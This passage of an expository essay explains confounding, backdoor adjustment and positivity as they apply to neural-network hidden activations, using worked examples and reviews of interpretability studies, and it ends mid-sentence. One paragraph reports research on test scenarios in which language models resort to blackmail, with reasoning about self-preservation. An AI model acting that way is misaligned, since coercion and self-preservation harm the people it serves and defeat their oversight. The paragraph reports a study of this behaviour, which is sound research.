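# What confounding can mean inside a neural network's representations

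## Confounding, adjustment and hidden activations: the basic ideas

Confounding is a gap between the association of X with Y and the effect of X on Y, which arises because some third thing influences both. The association can be much stronger or much weaker than the effect. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, gives the example of a pedestrian who looks up at the sky, followed by a second who does the same. The second may have copied the first, or both may have heard thunder.

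Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have borrowed the word "confounding" and much of the related vocabulary, including adjustment, intervention and mediator. They apply these terms to hidden activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Statisticians developed the vocabulary to study patients, drugs and fields of oats, where the variables are already defined. How much of it applies to a network depends on what could serve as the variables inside one.

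### Causal models and interventions

The formalism that interpretability researchers use goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, describes a system by a list of variables with one equation for each:

X_i = f_i(pa_i, ε_i)

Here pa_i stands for the direct causes of X_i (its "parents"), and ε_i for outside influences that the modeller leaves unexplained. Such a system of equations is a structural causal model. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* gives the same definition, listing the model's parts as external variables, internal variables, functions, and a probability distribution over the external variables.

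In a structural equation, the right-hand side determines the left. Pearl's later overview, *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease x and a symptom y, where y = βx + u. Algebra allows us to solve this for x, but reading the result as a structural equation would make the symptom a cause of the disease. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a causal diagram. An arrow allows an influence of any size, including zero, so the diagram's strong assumptions are its missing arrows, which rule influence out. Pearl also requires the outside influences to be independent of one another, so any influence that affects two variables must be included in the model as a variable, even if nobody can measure it.

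The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The altered model gives a distribution for Y, written P(y | do(x)), which Pearl calls the causal effect of X on Y. In contrast, the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) describes the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to be x.

### A hospital where the treatment does nothing

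Take a hypothetical hospital. Half its patients are severe cases and half are mild. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. A severe patient recovers with probability 0.3 and a mild one with probability 0.9, and the treatment makes no difference to either. For 1,000 patients the expected counts are these:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 120 of 400 recover (0.30) | 30 of 100 recover (0.30) |
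| Mild | 90 of 100 recover (0.90) | 360 of 400 recover (0.90) |
| All | 210 of 500 recover (0.42) | 390 of 500 recover (0.78) |

The treated group contains four severe patients for every mild one, and the untreated group has the reverse mix. As a result, the bottom row alone makes the treatment appear to lower the recovery rate by 36 percentage points.

In the diagram for this hospital, severity has one arrow into treatment and another into recovery. A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point, and a backdoor path from X to Y begins with an arrow into X. Treatment ← severity → recovery is such a path. It carries association between treatment and recovery, but no effect of either on the other.

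The remedy is to compare like with like. Pearl's backdoor criterion states when a set of variables Z is good enough for this. No member of Z may be a descendant of X (something X affects, directly or through other variables), and Z must block every backdoor path from X to Y. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path normally blocks the path. The exception is a variable where two arrows meet, a collider, which blocks the path as long as neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z. When Z meets the criterion, the effect follows from observations alone, by the adjustment formula:

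P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

In the hospital example, the joint distribution of severity, treatment and recovery factors into P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). An intervention on treatment overrides the doctors' decisions, so the factor P(x | z) drops out, and summing over z gives the adjustment formula, Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z). The ordinary conditional probability, Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), differs only in its weights. It weights each severity level by how common it is among the treated, or among the untreated, while adjustment uses how common it is among all patients. The adjusted recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6 both with and without treatment, so adjustment correctly gives an effect of zero.

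### What adjustment needs

The formula works only if P(x | z) exceeds zero for every z that occurs, a condition statisticians call positivity. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the "severe, untreated" cell would be empty, P(y | x, z) would be undefined there, and more data from the same hospital would not fill it. Hernán and Robins make the same point with heart transplants that always go to patients in critical condition. Positivity is required only for the variables in Z, so in the transplant example it need not hold for eye colour, and an analyst can often check it by looking for empty cells. The condition becomes a serious obstacle in a network, because the input fixes every hidden activation.

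The other main condition is that no confounding remains after adjusting for Z, and the data cannot confirm this. If doctors also prefer to give transplants to non-smokers, and nobody recorded smoking, then adjusting for severity is not enough, and the problem cannot be detected from the records. Hernán and Robins work through a table of twenty fictional heart patients in which, after adjustment for severity, the transplant has no effect on the risk of death (a risk ratio of 1). The same twenty rows fit a beneficial transplant if some unrecorded risk factor was more common among the treated patients, and a harmful one if it was less common. The data alone therefore do not identify the effect, which here would mean that the assumptions and the distribution of the data together leave only one possible value.

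A further requirement is that "set X to x" describe something definite. This is easy to miss because it holds almost automatically in a drug trial, where taking a pill is specific enough. Hernán and Robins imagine a man, Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms by the age of 40. If he gains them by exercising less, he has a fatal heart attack at 49; if he gains them by eating more, he does not. The effect of "gaining 20 kilograms" on his heart then has no single value, because the phrase covers several interventions with different results. Changes in body weight, blood pressure and social status are often ambiguous in this way. Changes along a direction in a network's activations may be too, so assuming that they are well defined requires an argument.

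### Confounding comes before confounders

So far we have discussed confounding, which is a property of a causal question about a particular X and Y. It concerns whether the association between them matches the effect of X on Y, and it can be defined precisely. Write Y_x for the value Y would take if X were set to x. There is no confounding given a set of variables S when Y_x is independent of X within each level of S. Applied researchers, though, usually ask whether a particular variable is a confounder, and that term is harder to define.

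The traditional definition of a confounder was a variable, fixed before the treatment, that is associated with the treatment and also with the outcome among people who had the same treatment. Hernán and Robins show how this definition fails, using the example of exercise and cervical cancer. Health-conscious women exercise more and go for more Pap smears. A precancerous lesion affects the smear result and also leads to cancer. The smear is therefore associated with both exercise and cancer, and exercise does not cause it, so by the old definition it is a confounder and the analyst should adjust for it. But exercise and cancer have no common cause here, so the unadjusted association is already correct. The smear result is a collider, and adjusting for it creates bias by opening a path between exercise and cancer. Epidemiologists call this M-bias, after the shape of the diagram.

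VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, tested six definitions from the literature against two requirements: controlling for all the confounders should be enough to remove confounding, and each confounder should, in some context, help to remove or reduce it. Most of the definitions fail at least one of these requirements.

One candidate definition counts any variable that blocks a backdoor path as a confounder. VanderWeele and Shpitser give a counterexample in which C1 affects treatment, outcome and C2, and C2 affects only treatment. The true effect is 0.25, the unadjusted estimate is 0.266, and adjusting for C2 alone gives a slightly worse estimate of 0.269. Adding C2 after adjusting for C1 changes nothing, so adjusting for C2 never helps even though it blocks a backdoor path. A stricter definition requires a confounder to belong to every adequate adjustment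 set. If adjusting for either of two variables would be enough, then neither counts as a confounder, although there is plainly confounding. In practice, analysts also use a working rule of dropping any variable whose inclusion changes the estimate by less than ten percent. This rule fails both requirements, because biases can cancel in the estimate and because a variable can shift the estimate away from the truth, as with the smear.

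Under the remaining definition, a variable is a confounder if it belongs to some minimally sufficient adjustment set, meaning a set that removes the confounding and has no smaller subset that also does. VanderWeele and Shpitser use "surrogate confounder" for a variable that can reduce bias but not eliminate it, usually because it is a proxy for something unmeasured. Applying the definition requires the full causal diagram, which analysts seldom have. For these cases, VanderWeele's *Principles of confounder selection* (2019) suggests adjusting for the causes of the treatment and the causes of the outcome, leaving out instrumental variables (roughly, those that affect the outcome only through the treatment), and adding proxies for unmeasured common causes.

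Under the 2013 definition, whether a variable is a confounder depends on which other variables the analyst has chosen to describe the patient with. Suppose height and weight together remove the confounding in a study, though neither does alone, and body mass index, which is computed from the two, also removes it by itself. Then all three are confounders. But body mass index is not one once height and weight are in the analysis, and neither height nor weight is one once body mass index is. VanderWeele and Shpitser find this consistent with how epidemiologists talk, and it probably is. The dependence on the analyst's choice becomes acute when the variables are features that a researcher picks out of a network's activation vector.

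Two other kinds of variable get mistaken for confounders. A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome. For example, a drug lowers blood pressure, and the lower pressure prevents a stroke. Adjusting for blood pressure would remove part of the effect under study, which is one reason the backdoor criterion excludes descendants of X. A collider is a common effect of two variables. In Pearl's illustration, somebody tosses two independent coins and reports that at least one came up tails. Anyone who then sees that the first coin is heads knows the second is tails, although neither coin influenced the other. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* gives a medical example. Smoking and preeclampsia (a disorder of pregnancy) can both lead to kidney disease, so a study restricted to kidney patients would find a misleading association between them.

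A variable's role depends on the causal quantity of interest, as *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* states in its glossary. For example, severity confounds the effect of treatment on recovery. But if the question is how age affects recovery, and older patients fall more severely ill, severity is a mediator.

### The parts of a network

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a(0) for the input and a(l) = f(a(l−1)) for the output of layer l, with a different function f for each layer. A hidden activation is the vector a(l) that an intermediate layer produces for one particular input, so each new input produces a new hidden activation at that layer.

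Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream. Layers add to it and do not replace it, so that, as *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) writes the update,

r(l+1) = r(l) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

The attention term is a sum over attention heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that each head gathers information from the streams of the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's stream. The MLP term comes from a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Because all components add their outputs to a shared space, a late component can use what a much earlier one added, even if the layers between them did not use it.

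A unit is a part of the network defined by its architecture, either one coordinate of a hidden activation or one component such as an attention head. Units are easy to list and manipulate but often hard to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated things.

A feature is something a researcher reads out of the activation and treats as a variable, most often the activation's component along some direction. If h is the activation and d is a unit vector in that direction, the feature's value is the dot product d·h. Joshi and colleagues define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, so separate evidence is needed to establish whether the subspace means anything.

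A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the hidden activations at one layer of a network. An accurate probe shows that the attribute can be decoded from that layer, but this is an association and doesn't establish that the network uses the information.

With a steering vector, by contrast, the researcher changes the hidden activation h while the model is running. They add a vector v, usually multiplied by a strength α, so that h becomes h + αv, and check whether the output changes as intended, for example, to more refusals or a more cheerful tone.

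In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The two inputs usually differ as little as possible. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a finer version, path patching, which changes only what one later head receives from earlier heads. Patching and steering are interventions in a fairly literal sense, and they are more direct than those epidemiologists can usually make. Joshi and colleagues write the replacement of a whole representation, with the rest of the computation left intact, as do(h := h̃).

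The adjustment formula assumes that X, Y and Z are already defined. In the hospital example they were, because severity, treatment and recovery were separate columns in the records. A hidden activation is a single vector, often with thousands of coordinates, and it does not come divided into variables. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence against dividing it by architectural component: single neurons and attention heads each respond to several kinds of feature, some representations seem to spread over more than one layer, and whole layers are too coarse. A researcher could divide the vector by directions instead, but would have to choose them, and the same vector can be written in infinitely many coordinate systems, each with its own candidates for X and Z. There is no definite answer to whether a feature's association with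 the output is confounded until the researcher has chosen a set of variables and specified what it would mean to change one while holding the others fixed.

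## The input as a common cause of hidden units

A network's architecture provides one list of variables, its units. If we use units as the variables, we can ask whether a unit's association with the output matches its effect on the output before settling the harder question of which features to pick out of an activation vector.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model in causal terms to study how it responds when researchers disable one of its layers. The input supplies the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. The activations and outputs are endogenous, meaning that structural equations compute them, and the network's connections are the arrows of the causal diagram. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) likewise treats the functions that compute each layer from the one before as the structural equations, with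 an input drawn at random from a distribution. A trained feedforward network has no counterpart to the ε_i terms in Pearl's equations, because the input determines the value of every unit. The only randomness is in which input the network receives.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines causal models without probability. Such a model is enough to work out what happens when somebody sets a unit to zero. To define confounding, we also need probability, because we have to compare an effect with an association, which exists only across many inputs.

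### Confounding relative to a distribution of prompts

Consider an invented network, whose figures all follow by arithmetic from four probabilities. Each prompt has two binary attributes: T = 1 if the topic is political, and R = 1 if the wording is rude. Of all prompts, 40% are political and rude, 40% are neither, 10% are political but polite, and 10% are rude but about something else. One hidden layer has two units, a = T and b = R, and the output is y = b. For 1,000 prompts, the number with y = 1 comes out as follows:

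| | a = 1 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 400 of 400 (1.0) | 100 of 100 (1.0) |
| b = 0 | 0 of 100 (0.0) | 0 of 400 (0.0) |
| All | 400 of 500 (0.8) | 100 of 500 (0.2) |

A researcher who only records activations would find that a predicts the output y well, since the mean of y is 0.8 when a = 1 and 0.2 when a = 0. But a has no effect on y. The mean of y is 0.5 whether the researcher forces a to 1 or to 0 on every prompt.

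This is confounding in the textbook sense, because the whole association between a and y runs through the backdoor path a ← T ← prompt → R → b → y. It also meets the formal definition, because y equals R whatever value the researcher forces on a, and R has a correlation of 0.6 with T. A unit that does affect the output can also be confounded. If the output were y = a + b, raising a from 0 to 1 would raise y by 1, but the observed difference in means would be 1.6.

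Political prompts tend to be rude for reasons outside the network. Perhaps politics makes people angry, or perhaps whoever compiled the prompts took them from a hostile forum. Pearl's rule that outside influences must be independent means that the causal model has to include some common source for T and R. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019), an early attempt to treat a network as a causal model, likewise infers from any dependence between input features that they have common parents outside the network. Treating the whole prompt as a single variable, as in the path above, also gives T and R a common source.

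Whether a and y are confounded therefore depends on the prompts as well as the network. If each attribute is present in half the prompts, and p is the share of prompts on which the two attributes agree, then the difference in the mean of y between a = 1 and a = 0 is 2p − 1. This difference is 0.6 for the prompts above, zero if the attributes are independent (p = 0.5), and −0.6 if political prompts are usually polite (p = 0.2). The weights are identical in all three cases, and a has no effect on y in any of them.

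Confounding cannot arise within a single prompt, because the input does not vary. If a prompt is both political and rude, the network gives a = 1, b = 1 and y = 1 on every run, so there are no cases with a = 0 to compare against, and a has no association with y. The effect of a on y is still well defined. If the researcher forces a to 0 on this prompt, y stays at 1, so the effect is zero. McGrath and colleagues define effects in this way, as the difference between two outputs for the same input when a component is set to one value and then to another. Averaging these differences over many prompts does not introduce confounding, because each comparison holds the prompt constant.

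### When the model samples its own tokens

So far the network has turned each prompt into an output in one pass. A chatbot instead computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random, appends it to the text and repeats. *Heads or Tails* (2025) keeps the causal model deterministic by treating the random numbers behind these draws as further exogenous variables. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do the same. With the letters changed slightly, their equations for step i are

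D_i = f(S_{i−1}), W_i = g(D_i, U_i)

where S_{i−1} is the text so far, D_i is the network's distribution over the next token, U_i is the sampler's noise, and W_i is the token it picks. The prompt and all the noise terms are independent of one another.

When a model samples tokens and reads them back as input, the prompt alone does not determine its later activations. Suppose the model sometimes opens its reply to a particular prompt with an angry remark about politicians. At later tokens, the activations of units that respond to politics and units that respond to rudeness will be correlated across runs. The sampled remark is a common cause of both, so a unit and the output can be confounded even when the prompt is fixed. The relevant distribution is then over the sampler's random choices.

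Sampling also creates something like a randomised trial. Given the text so far, the token W_i depends only on the noise U_i, which is independent of the noise at every later step. So among continuations of the same text, the association between the token drawn at step i and what follows is that token's effect. Positivity holds for every token with a nonzero probability. Some common sampling rules leave fewer such tokens, because they draw only from the k most likely tokens or from a set of likely tokens whose total probability passes a threshold.

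In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) study the reasoning text that some models write before answering. They keep part of the text, resample the rest many times, and measure how the kept part changes the outcome. In test scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail, they find that sentences about self-preservation have only a small causal impact. Counting how often such sentences accompany blackmail could have misled them, because the earlier text influences both.

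Working out what a particular reply would have been is harder. Chatzi and colleagues imagine a model that gives "blue" as its favourite colour, and ask how the same reply would have continued if that word had been "purple". Answering requires the original noise and depends on how the sampler turns noise into tokens, because two samplers can give every token the same probability and still produce different counterfactual replies. Chatzi and colleagues choose the Gumbel-max rule, which adds an independent random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to interventions inside the network, and infers the noise from the observed text. A researcher who wants only the average effect over many runs doesn't need to recover the noise or choose such a rule.

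Within a single pass, sampling changes nothing. The text so far still fixes every hidden activation, and this is what causes trouble for adjustment.

### What a researcher could adjust for

Suppose a researcher has only recordings of the invented network and wants to estimate the effect of a on y by backdoor adjustment. The obvious choice is to adjust for the full prompt, the source of all the confounding. Conditioning on the prompt fixes every earlier unit, so it blocks every backdoor path. In a simple layered network, conditioning on the whole previous layer also blocks every backdoor path in the diagram, because that layer contains all the direct causes of a.

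Both choices violate positivity. Among the 400 prompts that are political and rude, a is always 1, so the recordings contain no value of y for a = 0, T = 1 and R = 1. In each of the other three kinds of prompt, a also takes only one value. Chen and Darwiche (2024) analyse the general problem in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*. They call a variable functional if its parents determine its value, which makes its probability given its parents always 0 or 1. A functional cause cannot satisfy positivity when the adjustment set contains all its parents. Under their rule for reading independence off a diagram, whenever the conditioning set includes all the parents of a functional variable, the analyst must add that variable to the set. Conditioning on the previous layer therefore means conditioning on a itself, so a cannot vary among the cases being compared.

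Determinism can sometimes help identify an effect. Chen and Darwiche also give a case in which the analyst can identify an effect from observations only after learning that a certain hidden variable is functional. Adjusting for an observed variable is then enough, because its value determines the hidden variable's value. Determinism causes difficulty when the functional variable is the cause under study.

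Epidemiologists distinguish two kinds of positivity violation. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) calls a violation deterministic when a structural constraint, such as a law or a medical contraindication, rules out a treatment, and stochastic when a subgroup merely has few or no observations at some treatment values. Adjusting for the full prompt causes a deterministic violation.

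*Positivity* (2022) lists three remedies for deterministic violations, none of which helps here. An analyst can restrict the study to people who could have received either treatment, but every prompt fixes a, so no prompts would remain. They can estimate a different quantity, but the alternatives are informative only if both treatments are possible in some group. Or they can assume a parametric model to fill the gaps. With y = αa + βT + γR, for example, the recordings show only that γ = 1 and α + β = 0, because a equals T on every prompt. An effect of α = 5, offset by β = −5, fits as well as the true α = 0.

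Adjusting for b alone correctly gives an effect of zero. Unit b is not a descendant of a, and it blocks the backdoor path. Positivity also holds, because a is 1 on 80% of the prompts with b = 1 and on 20% of those with b = 0. Within each row of the table, the mean of y is the same for both values of a, so the adjusted mean is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 whether a is 1 or 0.

Adjusting for b works because prompts with the same value of b can still differ. Some rude prompts are political and some are not, and the topic changes a and can affect y only through a. In a deterministic network, adjustment always requires some aspect of the prompt that still varies after conditioning, changes the unit in question, and has no other open route to the output. The example was designed to include one. In a trained network, where a single attribute of the prompt may influence thousands of units, a researcher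 would have to find such an aspect and then argue that it has no other open route.

A researcher who does not know which units matter might adjust for all the other units in the layer. In a simple layered network, this is valid on the diagram because the other units are not descendants of a and the prompt can influence the output only through that layer. But in a wide layer, a varies very little once the other units are held fixed. Suppose the example has ten more units, each equal to T on 90% of prompts, and their deviations depend on unrelated details of the wording, independently of one another. Among prompts with b = 1 on which nine of the ten units are 1, the odds that a is also 1 are 4 × 9^8 to one, so the researcher would need about 172 million such prompts to expect even one with a = 0.

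Statisticians face the same tension in large observational studies. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) notes that adjusting for more variables makes it more plausible that no confounding remains, but also brings those variables closer to predicting the treatment perfectly, at least in some subgroups. The paper analyses strict positivity, which requires the probability of treatment to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. In several cases, this condition forces the difference between the treated and untreated groups' means, averaged across the variables, towards zero as the number of variables grows. A layer with many correlated units is unlikely to satisfy strict positivity.

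The problem is probably even worse for language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, under standard assumptions about architecture and training, different prompts almost surely give different hidden vectors at the last token. They also found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six models. The theorem concerns the complete vector, while adjusting for all the other units leaves one coordinate out. The omission would matter only if two prompts agreed on every remaining coordinate, which seems unlikely when there are hundreds or thousands of them. If the remaining coordinates identify the prompt, they also determine a, so adjusting for them is no better than adjusting for the prompt.

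In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each MLP, so conditioning on the MLP's neurons alone does not block every path from the prompt to the output. A researcher studying one of these neurons would also have to condition on the stream. But the stream at that token determines the neuron's value exactly, so positivity fails.

### Why this rarely gets in the way

Epidemiologists adjust for confounders because they often cannot assign the treatment, whereas researchers who study networks can. McGrath and colleagues describe the difficulties of causal analysis in networks as "almost the opposite" of those elsewhere: the researcher knows the causal model down to each parameter, can read every variable at once, and can intervene at will. Geiger and colleagues draw a similar contrast with weather, brains and economies. In the invented network, a researcher can find the effect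 of a by running the 1,000 prompts with a forced to 1 and again with a forced to 0. Each run gives 500 cases of y = 1, so the average effect is zero. This method requires no list of confounders. It also fills the empty cells, because the researcher can now observe a political, rude prompt with a = 0.

Researchers routinely intervene on hidden units. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), for example, describes interventions on individual MLP neurons in four small open language models. Each intervention sets a neuron to zero, to its average over a separate set of prompts, to its value on a different prompt, or to its value on a chosen source prompt. These interventions can have different effects, so the researcher has to say which one a claim concerns.

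The choice of prompts and sampling error also affect the estimate, but these are ordinary problems of experimental design rather than confounding. A unit may have a large effect on some prompts and none on others, so Asiaee asks researchers to state the distributions of inputs and interventions behind any reported average. For a score between 0 and 1, Asiaee's simplest bound requires 738 runs for a margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, provided the researcher fixes that number in advance.

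Confounding returns when researchers rely on associations to decide which units matter. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied five language models that had to copy a web domain or IP address from a record in the prompt. They ranked individual coordinates of the outputs of important attention heads, once by association and once by intervention. The association ranking was based on how much a coordinate's value reveals about whether the prompt is a retrieval question or arithmetic. The intervention ranking was based on how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls when the coordinate is set to zero. The rankings agreed on the top coordinate in only one model. In three others they picked different coordinates of the same head, and in the fifth they picked different heads.

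Confounding may not explain all of this disagreement. The association score is about the type of prompt, not the model's output, so the rankings would measure different things even without a common cause. Kadir and colleagues also suggest that several coordinates carry overlapping versions of the same signal, in which case removing one may have little effect. Still, the experiment shows that association was a poor guide to which coordinate had the largest effect.

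A researcher can also reintroduce the common cause by changing a unit through the prompt. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, changes units through the input because setting a unit directly to zero can, among other side effects, put the network into a state that no real input produces. The method moves the input so that the chosen units gradually fall towards zero, and records which other units change. In a small hand-built network that sorts points in a plane into four quadrants, the strongest links ran in both directions between early units, which detect the sign of a coordinate, and a later unit that represents the quadrant. A later unit in a feedforward network cannot affect an earlier one, so the backward links must come from the input, which moved both. Bleher treats a link as evidence that units help to encode the same feature, and for that purpose the method should detect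 a shared dependence on the input. Reading the link as the effect of one unit on another would be a mistake. The same mistake is possible with a and b. Switching from typical political prompts to typical non-political ones lowers a from 1 to 0, but it also lowers the mean of b from 0.8 to 0.2, and the output falls with it.

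## Backdoor adjustment for prompt attributes and for variables outside the network

Some researchers have combined backdoor adjustment with hidden activations to find out which parts of a network produce a certain behaviour. Others want to know, for example, whether a medical treatment works, and use a network only to turn X-rays or doctors' notes into numbers that they can adjust for. The statistics are similar, but doctors can treat patients with the same X-ray differently, whereas a unit's activation cannot vary between runs on the same prompt.

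### Adjusting for the topic of a prompt

Some topics attract more abuse than others, so a search for the units responsible for toxic output may pick out units that merely respond to a topic such as politics. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) treats the topic as a confounder and adjusts for it.

Their causal graph has four variables: the prompt q, represented as a vector; the activation n of one component; the toxicity y of the reply; and the topic x. The prompt affects toxicity both through n and by other routes. The topic affects both the prompt and toxicity, which creates the backdoor path q ← x → y. The aim is to find the prompt's indirect effect, which is the part of its effect on toxicity that passes through n.

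Let μ(q, q′) be the expected toxicity when the network receives prompt q but n takes the value it would have had under prompt q′. The indirect effect is then μ(q, q′) − μ(q, q). Fotouhi and colleagues estimate μ(q, q′) as a weighted average of recorded outcomes, E[w·y | q], with the weight

w = [π_nx(q, n, x) / π_nx(q′, n, x)] · π_x(q′, x), where π_z(q, z) = f(q) / f(q | z)

and f is a probability density. Bayes' rule turns this into a form that is easier to interpret:

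w = [f(n | q′, x) / f(n | q, x)] · [f(q) / f(q | x)]

The first factor changes the mix of activations from what q produces to what q′ would produce. The second factor corrects for topic by giving more weight to prompts that are unusual for their topic. In the hospital example, the same kind of weight would be 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a treated mild patient and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a treated severe one. The weighted treated group contains equal numbers of mild and severe patients, and its recovery rate is 0.6, the same as the adjustment formula gave. The method needs only one recorded run per prompt and no intervention on the network.

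Estimating these densities for long vectors tends to produce a few enormous weights, so Fotouhi and colleagues use entropy balancing, which chooses the weights directly. It looks for non-negative weights π_i that sum to one and make Σ π_i log π_i as small as possible, which keeps them as even as possible, subject to

Σ π_i g_i = 0

The vector g_i includes products of the prompt's coordinates with the variables to be balanced, after centring, so the constraint removes the correlations between the coordinates and those variables. The resulting weights are proportional to exp(−λ·g_i). A penalty on λ relaxes the constraint, and a heavier penalty moves the weights closer to the equal weights of an unadjusted analysis.

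In the experiments, two language models, Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini, completed prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's completions and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. To define topics, Fotouhi and colleagues used another language model, RoBERTa, to convert each prompt into a 768-dimensional vector. They then sorted the vectors into three clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of three centres. Toxicity rates in the three clusters were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz, and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini. They studied the models' MLPs, 25 in Bloomz and 33 in Phi-3-mini. Before balancing, they used principal component analysis to reduce both the prompt vectors and the activations to 25 dimensions.

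Adjusting for topic reduced the differences between the MLPs' estimated contributions, especially in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that toxicity is spread across more MLPs than an unadjusted analysis suggests.

The evidence for this is thin. The clusters' toxicity rates range only from 6.6% to 8.7%, so cluster membership accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance in Bloomz's toxicity labels, whatever the cluster sizes. Adjusting for such a weak predictor visibly changes the results, which is a little surprising, and some of the change may come from the weights themselves. Fotouhi and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. The natural test would be to mask the MLPs that the method identifies and check whether toxicity falls, which they leave for future work.

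Fotouhi and colleagues also warn that positivity may fail, because the prompt determines the activation. No recording combines prompt q with the activation that q′ would produce, unless the two prompts happen to produce the same activation. They hope to reduce the problem by compressing prompts and activations to 25 dimensions, which makes it more likely that different prompts could have produced a given activation.

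The topic variable has a similar problem. Balancing on topic should make the weighted average prompt vector the same in all three clusters. But k-means clusters occupy separate convex regions, and a weighted average of vectors from one region stays inside it. So if the balancing uses the same vectors as the clustering, no set of weights can equalise the averages. Compression may blur the boundaries between clusters, but it keeps the directions along which prompts vary most, and k-means clusters tend to differ along those directions. Because of the penalty, the method still returns weights, but they may balance the topics only partly.

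### The arrow from topic to output

The network's reply depends only on the text of the prompt and the sampler's random numbers. The random numbers are unrelated to the topic, so the topic can influence the reply only through the words of the prompt. If q is the complete prompt, the graph should have no separate arrow from topic to toxicity, so there is no backdoor path. The toxicity rate among replies to a given prompt is then the effect of using that prompt: P(y | do(q)) = P(y | q).

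Using GPT-4 to label the replies does not restore the arrow. GPT-4 might judge political replies more harshly, but its input is also only text. The arrow from topic to prompt is also doubtful in the experiment. A writer's choice of subject plausibly affects the wording, but the experiment's topic variable is a cluster label that k-means computes from the prompt, so it is an effect of the prompt.

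The best defence of the graph is that the estimator's q is a list of 25 numbers, while the network reads every token of the prompt. Two prompts with the same 25 numbers can differ in wording that affects the reply. If that wording is correlated with the 25 numbers across prompts, it confounds their association with toxicity. The topic may carry some of the information that the 25 numbers omit, so an arrow from topic to output could represent the influence of the omitted wording.

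This defence is coherent, but a label with three possible values can replace very little of what the compression discards. At best, the label is a surrogate confounder in VanderWeele and Shpitser's sense, a proxy that reduces bias without removing it. The effect of changing q's 25 numbers is also ambiguous, like the effect of gaining 20 kilograms, because many prompts share nearly the same numbers and some of those prompts may provoke much more abuse than others. Stronger compression helps with positivity but leaves more of the prompt outside q, where it can act as a confounder.

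Fotouhi and colleagues also object that activation patching does not remove the influence of topic. In the version they describe, the researcher runs a corrupted prompt twice, once unchanged and once with a clean activation restored. The topic is the same in both runs, so it cannot confound the comparison. Patching may well show that a unit responding to politics affects toxicity, but that effect is real, and the unit is a mediator that passes on information about the topic. A developer might still prefer to disable a unit that responds only to abuse, to preserve harmless political replies. That is a good reason to measure side effects, but the side effects are not confounding.

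Reweighting the prompts estimates the association that a unit would have with the output if the mix of topics were the same at every level of the unit's activation. In the invented network, a = T for political topics, b = R for rude wording, and the output is y = a + b. The raw difference in y between b = 1 and b = 0 is 1.6, although b's effect is 1. If each of the 200 prompts on which the two attributes disagree is given a weight of four, half the weighted prompts at each value of b are political. The mean of y is then 1.5 at b = 1 and 0.5 at b = 0, and the difference of 1 matches b's effect.

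The reweighting works here because topic is the only other thing that affects the output. If rude prompts also contained more exclamation marks, and a third unit responded to those marks and raised y, the weighted difference would still be too large. The method also cannot estimate the effect of a, because a never varies within a topic. Reweighting by topic could still be useful for screening units before intervening on them, since it should remove some that merely track the topic.

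### Dictionaries of average features

Computer vision researchers applied the backdoor formula to hidden activations several years earlier. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, trained a network to predict the objects near a given region of an image. They worried that a toilet, for instance, appears so often with a sink that the features for "toilet" would partly describe sinks. To prevent this, they replaced P(z | x), the probability of a surrounding object z given object x, with P(z), the overall probability of z, as in the backdoor formula.

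The confounder in their implementation is a fixed dictionary, with one vector for each object category. For the image collection MS-COCO this means 80 vectors, each the average feature of all regions in its category. The exact formula would average the network's predictions over all dictionary entries. To save computation, Wang and colleagues average the inputs to the final softmax instead (the softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities). Because they also make the scores linear, the result is

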